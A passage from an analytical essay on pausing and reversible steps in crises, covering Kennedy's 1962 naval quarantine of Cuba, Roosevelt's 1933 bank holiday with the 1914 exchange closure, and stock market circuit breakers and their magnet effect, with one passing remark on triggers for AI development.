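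On Wednesday, after reports that some Soviet vessels had stopped or turned around, Kennedy told the navy to leave ships alone for the time being so that others could turn back too. The tanker *Bucharest* identified itself and sailed on, over the objections of advisers who feared that Khrushchev would take this for weakness. The navy boarded no ships until Friday, when it stopped the *Marucla*, a Panamanian-owned freighter under Soviet charter. Kennedy chose it because boarding it would prove that the quarantine was real without directly affronting the Soviets.

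### Four questions to ask

Four questions help show how reversible a step is. Can we stop it ourselves? Does the harsher step stay available? Can the other side retreat? What gets worse in the meantime? The table applies them to three of Kennedy's choices, using what his advisers knew or argued at the time.

| | Private message to Khrushchev | Quarantine | Air strike on the missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
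| Can we stop it ourselves? | No, because he can't forget that Washington knows | Yes, with an order to the navy | No, the next move is his |
| Does the harsher step stay available? | Barely, in McNamara's view | Yes, but without surprise | Yes, and an invasion may be hard to avoid |
| Can the other side retreat? | Yes, out of public view | Easily at sea, less easily on land | Only after losing soldiers |
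| What gets worse meanwhile? | Building and deliveries both continue | Building continues | Surviving missiles may be fired, and Berlin is exposed |

The answers for the quarantine look good, but each needs a qualification. Kennedy could have recalled his ships with one order, but McNamara said firmly on 21 October that the United States could not lift the blockade while the weapons remained in Cuba. Domestic politics also made lifting it difficult. The sociologist Andreas Glaeser, in *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (2025), quotes a taped conversation in which the Kennedy brothers agree that Congress might have impeached the president if he had done nothing. To voters, ending the quarantine with the missiles still in place would have looked much the same as doing nothing. Leaders who ask whether they can stop a step should also ask whether they could accept the consequences of stopping it with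 nothing gained.

The air strike stayed available, but it became harder. Kennedy gave up surprise when he announced the quarantine, and by about 27 October the Soviet antiaircraft missiles were working together as a system. People can easily say that an option is still available without checking how much harder it has become to use.

The Americans thought carefully about how Khrushchev might retreat. His ships could turn back before anyone boarded them. On 25 October, the United Nations secretary-general, U Thant, asked the Soviets to keep their ships away from the interception area for a limited time and the Americans to avoid confronting them. Both sides accepted within a day. Khrushchev could now comply with a request from the United Nations rather than an order from Washington. Some evidence suggests that American diplomats had proposed U Thant's request.

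Kennedy and his advisers didn't always make it as easy as they could for Khrushchev to retreat. When drafting his speech of 22 October, Kennedy wanted to blame Khrushchev by name. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, agreed that this would make it harder for Khrushchev to reverse himself, but thought it would also be more effective.

Turning ships around was also much easier for Khrushchev than removing missiles that were already in Cuba. George observes that a blockade is fairly strong as a way to make an opponent stop doing something but weak as a way to make him undo what he has done. Kennedy wanted Khrushchev to stop the shipments and remove the missiles, and the quarantine was well suited only to stopping the shipments.

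### The missiles behind the blockade

The quarantine kept some weapons out. According to Morgan, the Soviets had planned to send 24 longer-range missiles, but Khrushchev called them back while they were still at sea. Ball had hoped for more, suggesting on 20 October that photographs might show there were no nuclear warheads in Cuba, in which case an effective blockade could make the missiles there useless. But most of the warheads had arrived by 10 October.

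Kennedy had been waiting to see whether construction on the island would stop, but by Friday, 26 October, aerial photographs showed crews racing to finish the missile sites. By one account, all the medium-range missiles were operational two days later.

On 22 October, Kennedy said that one of two questions to settle the next day was what to do if missile work continued. Kennedy's advisers never settled it, according to George. Some wanted to go straight from the blockade to an air strike, while others had in mind a series of smaller steps, and they still disagreed when the crisis ended. Morgan describes a related argument by the sociologist David Gibson, who studied how the advisers talked to one another. Gibson concludes that they could agree on the blockade only by no longer discussing certain risks, including the risk of having to bomb operational missiles if it failed.

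The lack of a deadline made this worse. Dixit and colleagues point out that a demand without a date invites the other side to stall. Kennedy saw the problem on 22 October, and by Thursday Bundy was warning that "a plateau here is the most dangerous thing". Restraint at sea may also have encouraged Khrushchev to raise his demands on Saturday, when he asked the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey. Dixit and colleagues say he was encouraged both by the navy's mild treatment of the first ships and by a newspaper column in which Walter Lippmann proposed such a trade.

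A more serious flaw in Kennedy's idea of holding an attack in reserve was that an invasion could easily have led to nuclear war. On 20 October, McNamara put the number of Soviet personnel in Cuba at 6,000 to 8,000, but Morgan gives the true figure as about 43,000. These forces had just over a hundred warheads for short-range weapons that they could have used against an invading army. American officials learned of these warheads only in 1992.

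This means that the option Kennedy preserved was worth much less than he thought. It doesn't count against choosing the quarantine, since an immediate attack would have run into the same weapons. On 26 October, during the extra days the quarantine had gained, McCone showed Kennedy a photograph of a rocket launcher and said that it might fire nuclear weapons at troops in the field, but nobody followed this up. Time to gather information is of little use if no one has the job of working out how each new item affects the plans.

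### Events that nobody in Washington controlled

Glaeser argues that Kennedy and Khrushchev had less control over each step of the quarantine than this account has so far suggested. Soldiers in barracks follow routines and distant superiors. Once they deploy and expect an attack, they rely more on nearby officers, their own training and what they can see. Communications also fail, so governments have to give crews the physical ability to fire before giving them permission. Yet each leader assumed that the other had ordered whatever his forces did.

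Two incidents on Saturday, 27 October, support this. A Soviet battery shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Khrushchev had forbidden this, but the Soviet commander on the island was unavailable and his subordinates, who expected an invasion, acted without him. Another U-2, which was collecting air samples near the North Pole to monitor Soviet nuclear tests, strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear missiles took off to protect it. The flight was routine and nobody had thought to cancel it, but Moscow could have mistaken it for reconnaissance before an attack.

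On 23 October, Kennedy had approved a plan for responding to the loss of an aircraft over Cuba. If the evidence of hostile action was clear, he expected his commanders to recommend immediate retaliation against the antiaircraft site responsible. When an aircraft was shot down, he held back. The plan's most useful feature was probably that it left the decision to him, or to McNamara if he was unavailable. An automatic reprisal would have killed Soviet soldiers while Khrushchev was offering a deal.

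The most disputed incident took place at sea the same day. Four Soviet submarines had sailed to Cuban waters, each carrying one nuclear torpedo that the Americans did not know about. McNamara had forbidden the navy to use live ammunition against Soviet vessels, so its ships signaled submarines to surface by dropping practice depth charges, small explosives about as powerful as a hand grenade. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of the signals, but it probably never reached the captains. Sailors on at least one destroyer had found that wrapping the charges in cardboard made them explode deeper, closer to the submarine.

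After days of pursuit, one of the submarines, B-59, had nearly empty batteries, and men were fainting from heat and bad air. When it surfaced, an American plane fired near it. Glaeser and Morgan agree that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, then ordered the boat to dive and spoke of using the nuclear torpedo, and that Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine group's chief of staff, who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it.

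Glaeser and Morgan differ about how close Savitsky came to using the torpedo. In Glaeser's account, Savitsky believed he was under attack and ordered the crew to ready it, until Arkhipov persuaded him to stop. Morgan thinks the danger was somewhat smaller than earlier writers believed. An officer carrying signaling equipment briefly blocked the ladder, which gave Arkhipov time to point out that the Americans were signaling, not attacking. B-59 then told the Americans to stop and stayed on the surface for more than a day. Glaeser notes that some of the eyewitness testimony about conditions on board is disputed. In either account, a decision that could have started a nuclear war depended on a few men who could not easily reach Moscow, and Kennedy could not have reversed it.

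Kennedy had worried about the submarines. Robert Kennedy recalled that on Wednesday the president asked whether they could avoid having their first encounter be with a submarine, and McNamara told him there was no alternative. Kennedy had less control over the navy's harassment of submarines than over any other part of the quarantine, but George, writing in 1971 without knowledge of the nuclear torpedoes, thought it was probably what convinced Khrushchev to turn his ships back.

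This complicates the advice to prepare harsher steps in parallel. Readying an air strike and an invasion kept those choices open for Kennedy, but it also persuaded Soviet officers that an attack was coming, which is why they fired on the U-2. Glaeser adds that the invasion timetable created its own deadline, because once the troops were nearly ready, invasion became the default if Khrushchev did not give way. Kennedy feared that events might gather momentum as they had in 1914. Leaders therefore need to consider how each preparation will look to a frightened officer on the other side.

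### The critics, and what ended the crisis

Some critics hold that Kennedy could have settled the matter quietly and created a dangerous public confrontation for little reason. They can cite McNamara, who said on the first evening that the missiles in Cuba did not change the strategic balance at all. On 20 October, Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, wanted to offer to withdraw American missiles from Turkey and evacuate the base at Guantanamo. Kennedy refused to give up the base but was willing to discuss the missiles in Turkey eventually. A week later he secretly promised to remove them.

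George replies that if Kennedy had made the same offer first, Khrushchev would have asked for too much, because he doubted Kennedy's determination and had not yet seen evidence of it. Dixit and colleagues report Soviet decisions that partly support both sides. On 22 October, before Kennedy's speech, the Presidium, the top Soviet decision-making body, decided not to let the crisis lead to war, so Khrushchev may have been open to a quiet approach. Three days later, its members were willing to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba, but they also agreed to look for a better deal. They would probably have used private talks to gain time.

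Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, made the opposite criticism of Kennedy. He still believed in 1969 that an air strike confined to the missile sites had been the only effective method, and that Kennedy had been "phenomenally lucky" to get the missiles out without one. George objects that Acheson ignores the threat and the concessions that Kennedy added at the end. Later historical evidence supports Acheson's view that Kennedy was lucky, but not his case for an air strike, which might have led Soviet crews to use weapons that Acheson didn't know they had.

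The quarantine did not remove the missiles by itself. George studies coercive diplomacy, the use of threats, often with concessions, to persuade an opponent to stop or undo something without going to war. He distinguishes a "try-and-see" approach, in which a government applies some pressure and waits, from an ultimatum, which combines a demand with a time limit and a credible threat. The quarantine was try-and-see, but on Saturday evening Kennedy turned to an ultimatum. He sent his brother to tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that Washington needed a commitment by the next day to remove the missiles, or it would remove them itself.

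Along with the threat, Kennedy offered a public pledge not to invade Cuba and a private promise to withdraw the missiles from Turkey within four or five months. He kept the promise about Turkey secret from most of his advisers. Khrushchev accepted on Sunday. Morgan adds that Khrushchev had felt he was losing control of events after the unauthorized attack on the U-2 and a letter from Castro urging a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded. Nobody in Washington could have planned on the attack or the letter.

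The order of events suggests that the threat and the trade ended the crisis, but that the quarantine made them possible. In the first week, Kennedy's adviser Sorensen tried to write a letter threatening an air strike, but could not word it in a way that a great power could accept. By the second Saturday, the Americans had shown that they would act, their forces were in place, and Khrushchev had named terms. He had been willing to trade missiles for a pledge since Thursday, two days before the ultimatum, so the threat seems to have settled when he would accept and perhaps on what terms. It is harder to say how much of his willingness came from the quarantine and how much from the military build-up around it.

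No one knows how much more time the quarantine could have bought if Khrushchev had refused. Morgan believes that Kennedy intended to order air strikes and an invasion on 29 or 30 October, and Glaeser also thinks an invasion was more likely than not. George doubts that Kennedy would have ordered an air strike immediately, and thinks he did not know what he would do next. McNamara later said that he would have recommended tightening the blockade first by adding fuel, which Kennedy had left off the list.

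## Using the time a pause buys: bank holidays

The quarantine gave Kennedy extra days, but his advisers never settled what to do if work on the missiles continued. In contrast, after President Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States in March 1933, officials in Washington had to work out within about a week how to reopen them without another run by depositors. One official already had parts of a plan locked in a safe, which helped. Michigan had closed its banks three weeks earlier without a plan, and depositors in other states had begun to withdraw their money.

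### How closing a bank can stop a run

A bank promises to return deposits whenever depositors ask, but makes long-term loans with much of the money. As Diamond (2007) explains in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, a bank can't sell those loans quickly at a high price. It can therefore run out of money even if every borrower would have repaid in full.

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) set out the standard model of a bank run. The following example uses its structure with invented numbers. A hundred people each deposit $1, and the bank invests it all. Each dollar returns $2 after two years, but only $1 if the bank pulls it out after one. At the end of the first year, 25 depositors discover that they need their money immediately, while the other 75 can wait. The bank can't tell who is who. It promises $1.20 to anyone who withdraws after a year, pays people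 in the order they arrive, and shares whatever is left among the rest a year later.

If only the 25 withdraw, the bank pays them $30 and leaves $70 invested. This grows to $140, so each patient depositor gets about $1.87 instead of the $1.20 they would get by withdrawing early. But if all 100 ask for their money, the bank has $100 to meet promises of $120. It pays the first 83 people in the queue and has nothing for the others. A patient depositor who expects this should join the queue too, because anyone who waits will get nothing.

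More generally, if a fraction f of the depositors withdraw early, each of those who wait receives, in dollars,

2 × (1 − 1.2f) / (1 − f)

This falls below $1.20 once f passes two-thirds. A patient depositor who expects fewer withdrawals than that should wait, and one who expects more should run. If everyone shares either expectation, it comes true. Depositors can switch expectations even if the bank's investments get no worse, and in Diamond and Dybvig's model almost anything could prompt the switch.

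Now suppose the bank announces in advance that it will pay the first 25 people who ask and then close until the second year. Patient depositors know that $70 will stay invested however long the queue gets, so they can count on their $1.87 and have no reason to withdraw early. The threat of closing prevents the run, so the bank never has to turn anyone away.

This works this well because the bank knows that exactly 25 people will need their money. If the number could be from 20 to 40, a bank that closes after paying 25 might leave people in need with nothing. Diamond and Dybvig show that government deposit insurance can do better in that case, because it reassures patient depositors and still lets the bank pay everyone who needs cash. They think a government is the natural provider because it can raise taxes to fund the insurance.

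### Why people run when they expect a closure

The bank's threat to close also has to be believable. If depositors run anyway and the first 25 at the counter are a random mix, only about six of them will need the money. About 19 others with urgent bills will still be waiting when the bank closes, and a government that cares about them will want to reopen it.

*Bank Runs and Institutions* (Ennis and Keister, 2009) shows that once a run is under way, freezing all remaining deposits is usually not the best response, because it hurts some people badly. A well-meaning government would allow more withdrawals. But depositors can foresee this, and the more money they expect to leave the bank after its supposed closure, the more reason they have to run. In a companion paper, Ennis and Keister find that an authority that can't bind itself in advance will suspend payments only partly. This may not be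 enough to deter a run, and in the worst case nearly everyone joins it.

State governments made many such compromises in 1933. *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber, 2009) reports a press list from 4 March that showed banks closed in 28 states, while 11 (the list counted the District of Columbia as a state) let depositors withdraw a small share of their money, often 5%. Later that month, Massachusetts let people withdraw $10 for food, fuel and medicine, according to *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions* (Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer, 2023). These compromises are hard to object to, so a government can't easily promise in advance not to make them.

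People who think their bank may close tomorrow have a reason to withdraw today, even if they trust it completely, because they will need cash while it is closed. A government considering closing banks therefore has to act before people expect it to. If it closes only some banks, depositors at the others have a reason to worry that theirs will be next.

### Michigan closes alone

The Michigan holiday followed a failed rescue, which Awalt (1969) describes in *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933*. Awalt was acting Comptroller of the Currency at the time, the federal official in charge of national banks, but he wrote his account 25 years later. In January 1933, depositors were withdrawing $2.5 million to $3 million a week from the Detroit banks. A federal loan could have kept the Union Guardian Trust Company open, but only if Henry Ford agreed that his company's $7.5 million deposit there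 would be repaid only after the new loan. Ford refused and said that if the trust company closed, he would immediately withdraw $25 million from another Detroit bank.

Awalt at first opposed a holiday in Michigan because he felt sure it would spread. But he would not let Ford get his money out ahead of everyone else, so he said he could not allow the two large Detroit banks to open the next morning. At about one o'clock on 14 February, Governor William Comstock ordered the state's banks closed for eight days, but the closure lasted until the national holiday began.

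Silber's weekly figures for currency held by the public show what happened next.

| Date (1933) | Currency held by the public | Events in the week before |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | $5.47 billion | |
| 15 February | $5.56 billion | Michigan closes its banks |
| 22 February | $5.70 billion | Ohio's governor rules out a holiday |
| 1 March | $6.43 billion | Maryland closes its banks |
| 8 March | $7.25 billion | Restrictions reach every state, and the national holiday begins |
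| 15 March | $6.98 billion | The first banks reopen |
| 22 March | $6.32 billion | More banks reopen |
| 29 March | $6.07 billion | |

Silber argues that the Michigan holiday caused the panic it was meant to prevent by confirming people's fears that the banks were unsafe. The table only partly supports this, because almost nine-tenths of the increase came after 22 February, more than a week after Michigan closed its banks. The Michigan holiday seems to have started a panic that each new closure made worse.

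Other governors saw the danger. The governors of Ohio and Indiana publicly denied that they would declare bank holidays. On 24 February, Maryland's governor, Albert Ritchie, said he saw no justification for the recent withdrawals and announced a holiday for the next day to stop them.

Wigmore (1987), in *Was the Bank Holiday of 1933 Caused by a Run*, emphasizes a different fear, that Roosevelt would reduce the fixed amount of gold that anyone could then get for a dollar. Many investors expected him to do so and rushed to get gold while they could. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the largest of the central bank's twelve regional banks, lost 61% of its gold reserves between 1 February and 4 March, and its counterpart in Chicago refused to help. New York's commercial banks said they would rather stay open and take their losses. Wigmore concludes that the shortage of gold forced New York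 to close its banks when it did. But he also lists fear of a general bank holiday among the causes of the rush for gold, so the state closures are part of his account too.

Michigan's bank holiday gave the state almost three weeks, but it accomplished little in that time. The governor could close banks but could not issue money or provide the capital they lacked. According to the editors' notes to Awalt's memoir, Henry Ford and his son Edsel offered on 24 February to finance two new banks if they could choose the managers, but both existing banking groups turned them down.

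President Hoover would not declare a national bank holiday unless President-elect Roosevelt agreed to call Congress into session to pass emergency laws. Hoover's attorney general had told him that his legal authority was weak. Roosevelt would not take responsibility before his inauguration on 4 March. By that morning, every state had closed its banks or restricted withdrawals, so most of the harm of a national closure had already occurred. But the rules differed from state to state, and nobody was in charge of reopening the banks.

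### One week with every bank closed

Roosevelt's proclamation closed all banks for four days from Monday, 6 March. Dighe points out in *Saving Private Capitalism* that a national holiday couldn't set off runs in other states, as the state holidays had, because no banks were left open. It was also a much harsher step. Silber notes that American banks had often refused to pay out cash in earlier panics, but the whole payments system had never stopped. Officials had to write special rules to keep food moving.

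The four days ran out on Thursday, 9 March, before anyone had decided which banks to reopen. Roosevelt extended the holiday that night without setting a new end date. People waited to hear his plan, although Silber remarks that they might have been horrified to see the president abandon his schedule. One likely reason they waited is that Congress had passed the Emergency Banking Act that day, in about nine hours, so they could see progress. People in Michigan had been given no comparable reason to expect that more time would help when their state's eight days ran out.

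The officials could move so fast because they had already done some of the work. Months earlier, Awalt had helped prepare two bills, one to let the government reorganize troubled banks and one to let banks raise money by selling a new kind of share. Neither had reached Congress, and he had kept the drafts locked up, but both went into the new law. The overall plan came from Ogden Mills, Hoover's Treasury secretary, who stayed on for several days to help the incoming officials. On 4 March, Mills proposed putting all banks "on the same closed basis" and then reopening them in stages, starting with the strongest.

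Mills, Awalt and their colleagues sorted the banks into three classes. Class A banks could pay all their depositors and open immediately. Class B banks needed help before they could open. Class C banks would stay closed unless someone reorganized them. Early on 8 March, Awalt telegraphed the twelve chief examiners for lists of the national banks in each class, due by six that evening. An assistant spent the night marking the banks on a map with coloured pins. The map showed that they were reasonably well spread across the country, but there were too few to get business moving again.

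Awalt told a Senate committee that he could open about 2,600 national banks without the new law and 5,300 with it, because the law let the Federal Reserve issue emergency currency backed by a bank's ordinary assets rather than gold. A bank could now open if it was solvent and had assets to borrow against, even if it couldn't pay everyone at once. By creating a new source of cash, officials made more banks fit to open, which they could not have done by studying the banks more closely.

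Officials had no time to study the banks closely. Examiners normally visited a bank twice a year, and their reports went out of date quickly in 1933. Dighe describes how the head of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, faced with 800 reports to read over a weekend, instead sat down with a local bank president and listed the banks they both thought were sound. When Roosevelt read out a draft of his radio speech promising to reopen only sound banks, Awalt began to warn him that there might be exceptions. Roosevelt cut him off and repeated that they would open only sound banks.

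The officials preferred opening too many banks to opening too few. The head of the San Francisco Reserve Bank spent an evening refusing to approve the reopening of the Bank of America, which had about a million depositors in California. By Dighe's account, he also refused to take responsibility for keeping it closed, and the new Treasury secretary, William Woodin, replied that it would then open. Awalt remembers the Reserve Bank head finally agreeing to recommend reopening at about two in the morning.

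His agreement was worth seeking so late at night because the banks would need cash from the Federal Reserve if depositors demanded their money when the doors opened, and nobody knew whether they would. Awalt and Woodin reasoned that once a Reserve Bank had approved a bank, it would have to support that bank completely. The Federal Reserve Board in Washington didn't want that responsibility, and the argument grew bitter before the Treasury got its way. On 11 March, Roosevelt promised to ask Congress to cover any losses the Reserve Banks made on emergency loans.

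This amounted to an implied guarantee of deposits in the reopened banks. The government never formally announced it, but the *New York Times* reported that some bankers believed the government was guaranteeing deposits "not officially but morally". Because Roosevelt was preparing to pay every depositor who wanted to withdraw, he also avoided the problem that Ennis and Keister describe, of having to convince people that he would keep the banks closed even while they suffered. By contrast, when Cyprus and Greece closed their banks in the 2010s, limits on withdrawals remained after the banks reopened.

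On Sunday evening, 12 March, Roosevelt explained the plan on the radio to an estimated 60 million people and told them their money would be safer in a reopened bank than under the mattress. Banks in the twelve cities with a Federal Reserve Bank opened on Monday, those in about 250 other cities on Tuesday, and the rest from Wednesday. Mills had hoped that a good start by the strongest banks would restore confidence before the weaker ones reopened.

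### What brought the money back

On Monday, people queued to deposit money. By the end of the month, they had returned two-thirds of the currency they had withdrawn since early February, or $1.18 billion out of $1.78 billion. Most of the emergency currency turned out to be unnecessary. But the currency held by the public did not fall back to its early February level until June.

The New York Stock Exchange, which had closed along with the banks, reopened on Wednesday, 15 March. The Dow Jones Industrial Average rose by 15.34% that day, which Silber calls the largest one-day rise ever. Because the rise reflected nearly two weeks of news, Silber compares it with the movement normally expected over eight trading days, which was about 7% at the time. The rise was about twice that, just enough to be statistically significant. Newspapers gave most of the credit to the bank reopening and some to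 Roosevelt's plans to cut government spending.

Economic historians disagree about why depositors came back. Formal deposit insurance can't be the explanation, because it didn't start until January 1934 and at first covered only $2,500 per account. Silber gives most of the credit to the implied guarantee. People who understood banking knew that officials couldn't examine thousands of banks in a week. The Federal Reserve's unlimited supply of cash gave them another reason to believe Roosevelt. But the public knew nothing of Roosevelt's promise to the Reserve Banks, and Silber admits that most Americans never saw the newspaper reports of a guarantee. He suggests that the administration set out to convince business leaders and bankers first, and the public through them.

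Dighe thinks that Silber dismisses the examiners' review too quickly. People were afraid that their banks were insolvent, and newly printed money wouldn't obviously calm that fear. The review had serious flaws, but the public had little way of knowing, and even the *Wall Street Journal* didn't question it. Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2021), in *The Logic and Legitimacy of Bank Supervision*, also emphasize the examiners, who had known for years which banks were in trouble but had lacked the power to close them. During the holiday they could, and keeping some banks closed made it easier to believe that the others were sound. In this view, neither Roosevelt's political skill nor the examiners' judgment would have been enough alone.

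Bank records give some evidence that the review mattered to depositors. Jaremski and colleagues find that banks that reopened quickly attracted more deposits than those that reopened only a few weeks later, and that late reopeners suffered for the rest of the decade. Roosevelt had asked people not to read anything into the reopening date. Depositors relying only on a guarantee that covered every reopened bank would have had little reason to care when theirs opened. Some may have taken their money to the first open bank and left it there, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap that lasted for years.

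The third explanation is that Roosevelt took the country off the gold standard. He immediately banned private gold dealings and restricted currency trading, and from mid-April he let the dollar fall. Wigmore considers these measures the main reason for the calm that followed. He criticizes the bank review even more harshly than Silber does, quoting officers of the New York Reserve Bank who wrote that it was "not humanly possible" to judge some of their banks accurately. In a 1990 article that Silber quotes, Peter Temin and Wigmore dismissed the holiday itself, arguing that share prices rose only once Roosevelt had clearly committed himself to inflation, and that the markets had been quiet for the first month. Silber objects that this ignores the jump on 15 March.

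The fall in the dollar came too late to explain why depositors returned money in March. The expectation of a cheaper dollar doesn't explain it either, because that had made people withdraw gold. The restrictions on gold are a better explanation, at least for part of the money. On 8 March, the Federal Reserve announced that it would publish the names of people who had withdrawn gold since 1 February and not returned it. According to Jaremski and colleagues, people returned about $630 million in gold coin and certificates that month, roughly half of all the currency that came back. The guarantee and the review more plausibly explain the other half, which was ordinary cash that people could have kept at home without much fear of punishment. Their effects are hard to separate because the Reserve Banks were expected to stand behind the banks they had approved.

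The holiday mainly gave officials time to prepare. By the time the first customers arrived, they had a law, a supply of cash and a commitment from the Federal Reserve. They had learned little about the banks that they hadn't already known or could not have guessed. They also risked letting weak banks open, which was the easier mistake to correct, because a weak bank could get more capital later as long as its depositors stayed calm. In September, the head of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, the government's emergency lender, told a meeting of bankers that half the banks represented there were insolvent. His agency eventually invested $1.17 billion in 6,105 banks.

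Keeping a bank closed was hard on the people who depended on it. In mid-April, 4,215 banks with nearly $4 billion in deposits were still closed, and many small communities had no bank at all for months. The holiday ended quickly for most depositors partly because these banks stayed closed.

### The long closure of 1914

The emergency currency of 1933 copied an older remedy. When war broke out in Europe in the summer of 1914, Americans feared that European investors would sell their American shares and take the proceeds home in gold. The New York Stock Exchange closed on 31 July and did not resume trading in shares until December. Nobody knew in advance how long the closure would last, whereas today's automatic trading halts have a fixed length.

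An exchange can stay closed for months more easily than a bank can, because people who can't sell their shares may lose money or miss an opportunity but can still buy food. In 1914 the exchange closed while the banks kept operating, and the government used the time to make sure the banks could stay open. Treasury Secretary William McAdoo invoked the Aldrich-Vreeland Act, a 1908 law that allowed banks to issue emergency currency, and about $386 million of it went into circulation. By the time share trading resumed, the new Federal Reserve Banks had also opened.

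Silber credits this currency with defusing the crisis, and thinks its success helped people trust the similar notes of 1933. The currency was available in 1914 only because Congress had extended the Aldrich-Vreeland Act by a year in December 1913, to guard against a panic while the Federal Reserve was getting started. The Act was originally due to expire on 30 June 1914, a month before the exchange closed.

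## Setting triggers in advance: stock market circuit breakers

In 1914 and 1933, someone had to decide, on the day, to close the exchange or the banks. Since 1988, American stock exchanges have made that decision in advance. If prices fall by a published amount, trading stops automatically and usually restarts a few minutes later.

### Orders and rules

An official who decides when to pause trading can take account of everything known at the time. They might let a market fall 7% on news of a war, yet stop it after a 4% fall that looks like a computer fault. But the official has to notice the problem, consult colleagues and accept the blame for closing the market, while prices keep falling.

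A rule avoids most of that delay, but a price threshold can't distinguish a panic from a sensible reaction to bad news. According to *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020), exchanges base some halts on preset figures and leave others to a regulator's discretion.

Both discretionary and preset shutdowns give people a reason to act early. Depositors in 1933 withdrew money because they expected bank closures, and they could worry for weeks because a governor could order one on any evening. Traders who know the threshold for a halt have little to fear while prices are far above it, but much more as prices approach it.

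Automatic triggers are best suited to steps that are easy to undo. If an exchange halts trading unnecessarily, its customers can't trade for a few minutes. Kennedy could not have undone a reprisal for the U-2 shot down over Cuba, so it was better to leave that decision to him.

### How the American rule works

The American rule measures how far the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, has fallen from the previous day's close. The text published by the SEC, the US securities regulator, sets thresholds at 7%, 13% and 20%. Crossing either of the first two between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. stops trading on every US stock exchange for 15 minutes. A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day.

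If the index closes at 5,000 on Monday, Tuesday's thresholds are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000. If the index reaches 4,650 at 10:00, trading stops until 10:15. The index can then fall another 300 points before the next halt. If it first reaches 4,650 at 3:30, trading continues, probably because a halt so late would leave little time to trade before the 4:00 close.

Each day's thresholds are based on the previous day's close. If the index ends Tuesday at 4,400, Wednesday's thresholds are 4,092, 3,828 and 3,520. A market can therefore fall a long way over several days without reaching the second threshold. Kodres points out in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* that this happened in early 2020. Share prices fell by about 33% from their peak, but never by 13% in a day before the cutoff.

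The levels in this example are close to real ones. In April 2025, when S&P 500 futures (contracts to buy or sell the index at a later date) stood at about 5,110, Newsquawk's *US Equity Market Circuit Breakers* listed thresholds of 4,755.25, 4,450.75 and 4,095.50. Trading did not stop that month. Butler's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers Explained* dates the last market-wide halt in the United States to 2020.

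### From the 1987 crash to the present rule

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 508 points, or 22.6%, according to the stock exchange IEX. President Reagan's administration set up the Brady Commission to investigate. The commission put some of the blame on portfolio insurance, a strategy in which investors protect themselves by selling more futures as share prices fall. Kodres notes that later studies have questioned how much this strategy contributed to the crash.

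The commission recommended circuit breakers and saw that the stock and futures markets would have to stop together, because traders who can't sell in one will move to the other. It hoped a halt would give people time to think and keep prices from falling further than the news justified, but it did not expect a halt to reverse a fall.

The first version measured falls in points on the Dow. On 27 October 1997, it halted trading from 2:36 to 3:06 p.m. after the index fell 350 points. By 3:30 the fall had reached the second threshold, 550 points, and the market closed early. Prices stabilized the next day. By 1997 the Dow had risen so far that 350 points were only about 4.5% of its value, compared with almost 16% just before the 1987 crash. The thresholds had become much tighter because nobody had raised them fast enough to keep up with the index.

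Regulators and exchanges then switched to percentages and set much wider thresholds. The current circuit breakers date from April 2013 and use the S&P 500 instead of the Dow. According to CME Group's *S&P 500 Price Limits*, in October 2020 the exchange widened the limit on overnight price moves for S&P 500 futures from 5% to 7% and added a second limit of 3.5% on sudden moves. During a market-wide halt, these futures now reopen after ten minutes, so stock traders can see a price before their own market reopens five minutes later.

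### The magnet effect

A trader who expects a halt may sell sooner to avoid being locked in. If enough traders do so, they push the price to the threshold and cause the halt they feared. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, show how it could happen even in a market with no panic or hidden information. In their model, two investors trade one stock. The first judges its prospects correctly, and the second is too pessimistic. Each knows the other's view but keeps their own. The first borrows from the second to buy extra shares. If the price falls by a set percentage, the market closes for the rest of the day.

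While the market is open, the optimist can sell shares gradually as the price falls. Once it closes, he can't sell, and a large enough fall would leave him owing more than he owns. So at the moment of closure, he is willing to hold only shares he can pay for with his own money. The pessimist must be willing to hold shares too, so the price must fall to what the pessimist thinks they are worth.

Without a circuit breaker, the price is a weighted average of the two valuations. If the optimist values a share at A, the pessimist values it at B, and the optimist owns a fraction w of all wealth, the price is

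1 / (w/A + (1 − w)/B)

Suppose A is $100, B is $98 and the optimist owns 90% of the wealth. The price is then about $99.80. If the market is about to close, the price has to be $98, so the threat of closure alone lowers it by $1.80. Both investors see the closure coming, so more of this drop occurs as the price nears the threshold. If each investor owned half the wealth, the price would start at $98.99 and drop by only about $1. This explains one of the model's odder results, that a circuit breaker adds the most volatility when pessimists own very little.

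Chen and colleagues also calculated the effect for a stock whose underlying value typically moves by 3% a day and a circuit breaker with a 5% threshold. Early in the day, volatility near the threshold reaches 6%, compared with at most about 3.2% without a circuit breaker. With a quarter of the day left, it reaches only 4.5%, because a halt would lock investors in for less time. Higher volatility makes the price more likely to hit the threshold in the next few minutes. The circuit breaker prevents some daily swings over 6.5% but makes swings of 4.5% to 6.5% more common.

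A threshold based on prices from before the rule existed will therefore stop the market more often than its designers expect. People setting triggers for AI development may not even have a comparable history to study.

The model's market stays closed for the rest of the day, so it describes the 20% threshold better than a 15-minute halt. The model also assumes that the price could fall by any amount during the closure, which forces the optimist to give up all borrowing. When Chen and colleagues limited how far the price could move, the original result held if the optimist owned 30% or 60% of the wealth. At 90%, the share in their main example, the circuit breaker instead raised the price and reduced volatility. The magnet effect therefore depends on how far traders fear the price could fall while they can't trade, and it is probably weaker for short halts.

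### Is the magnet real?

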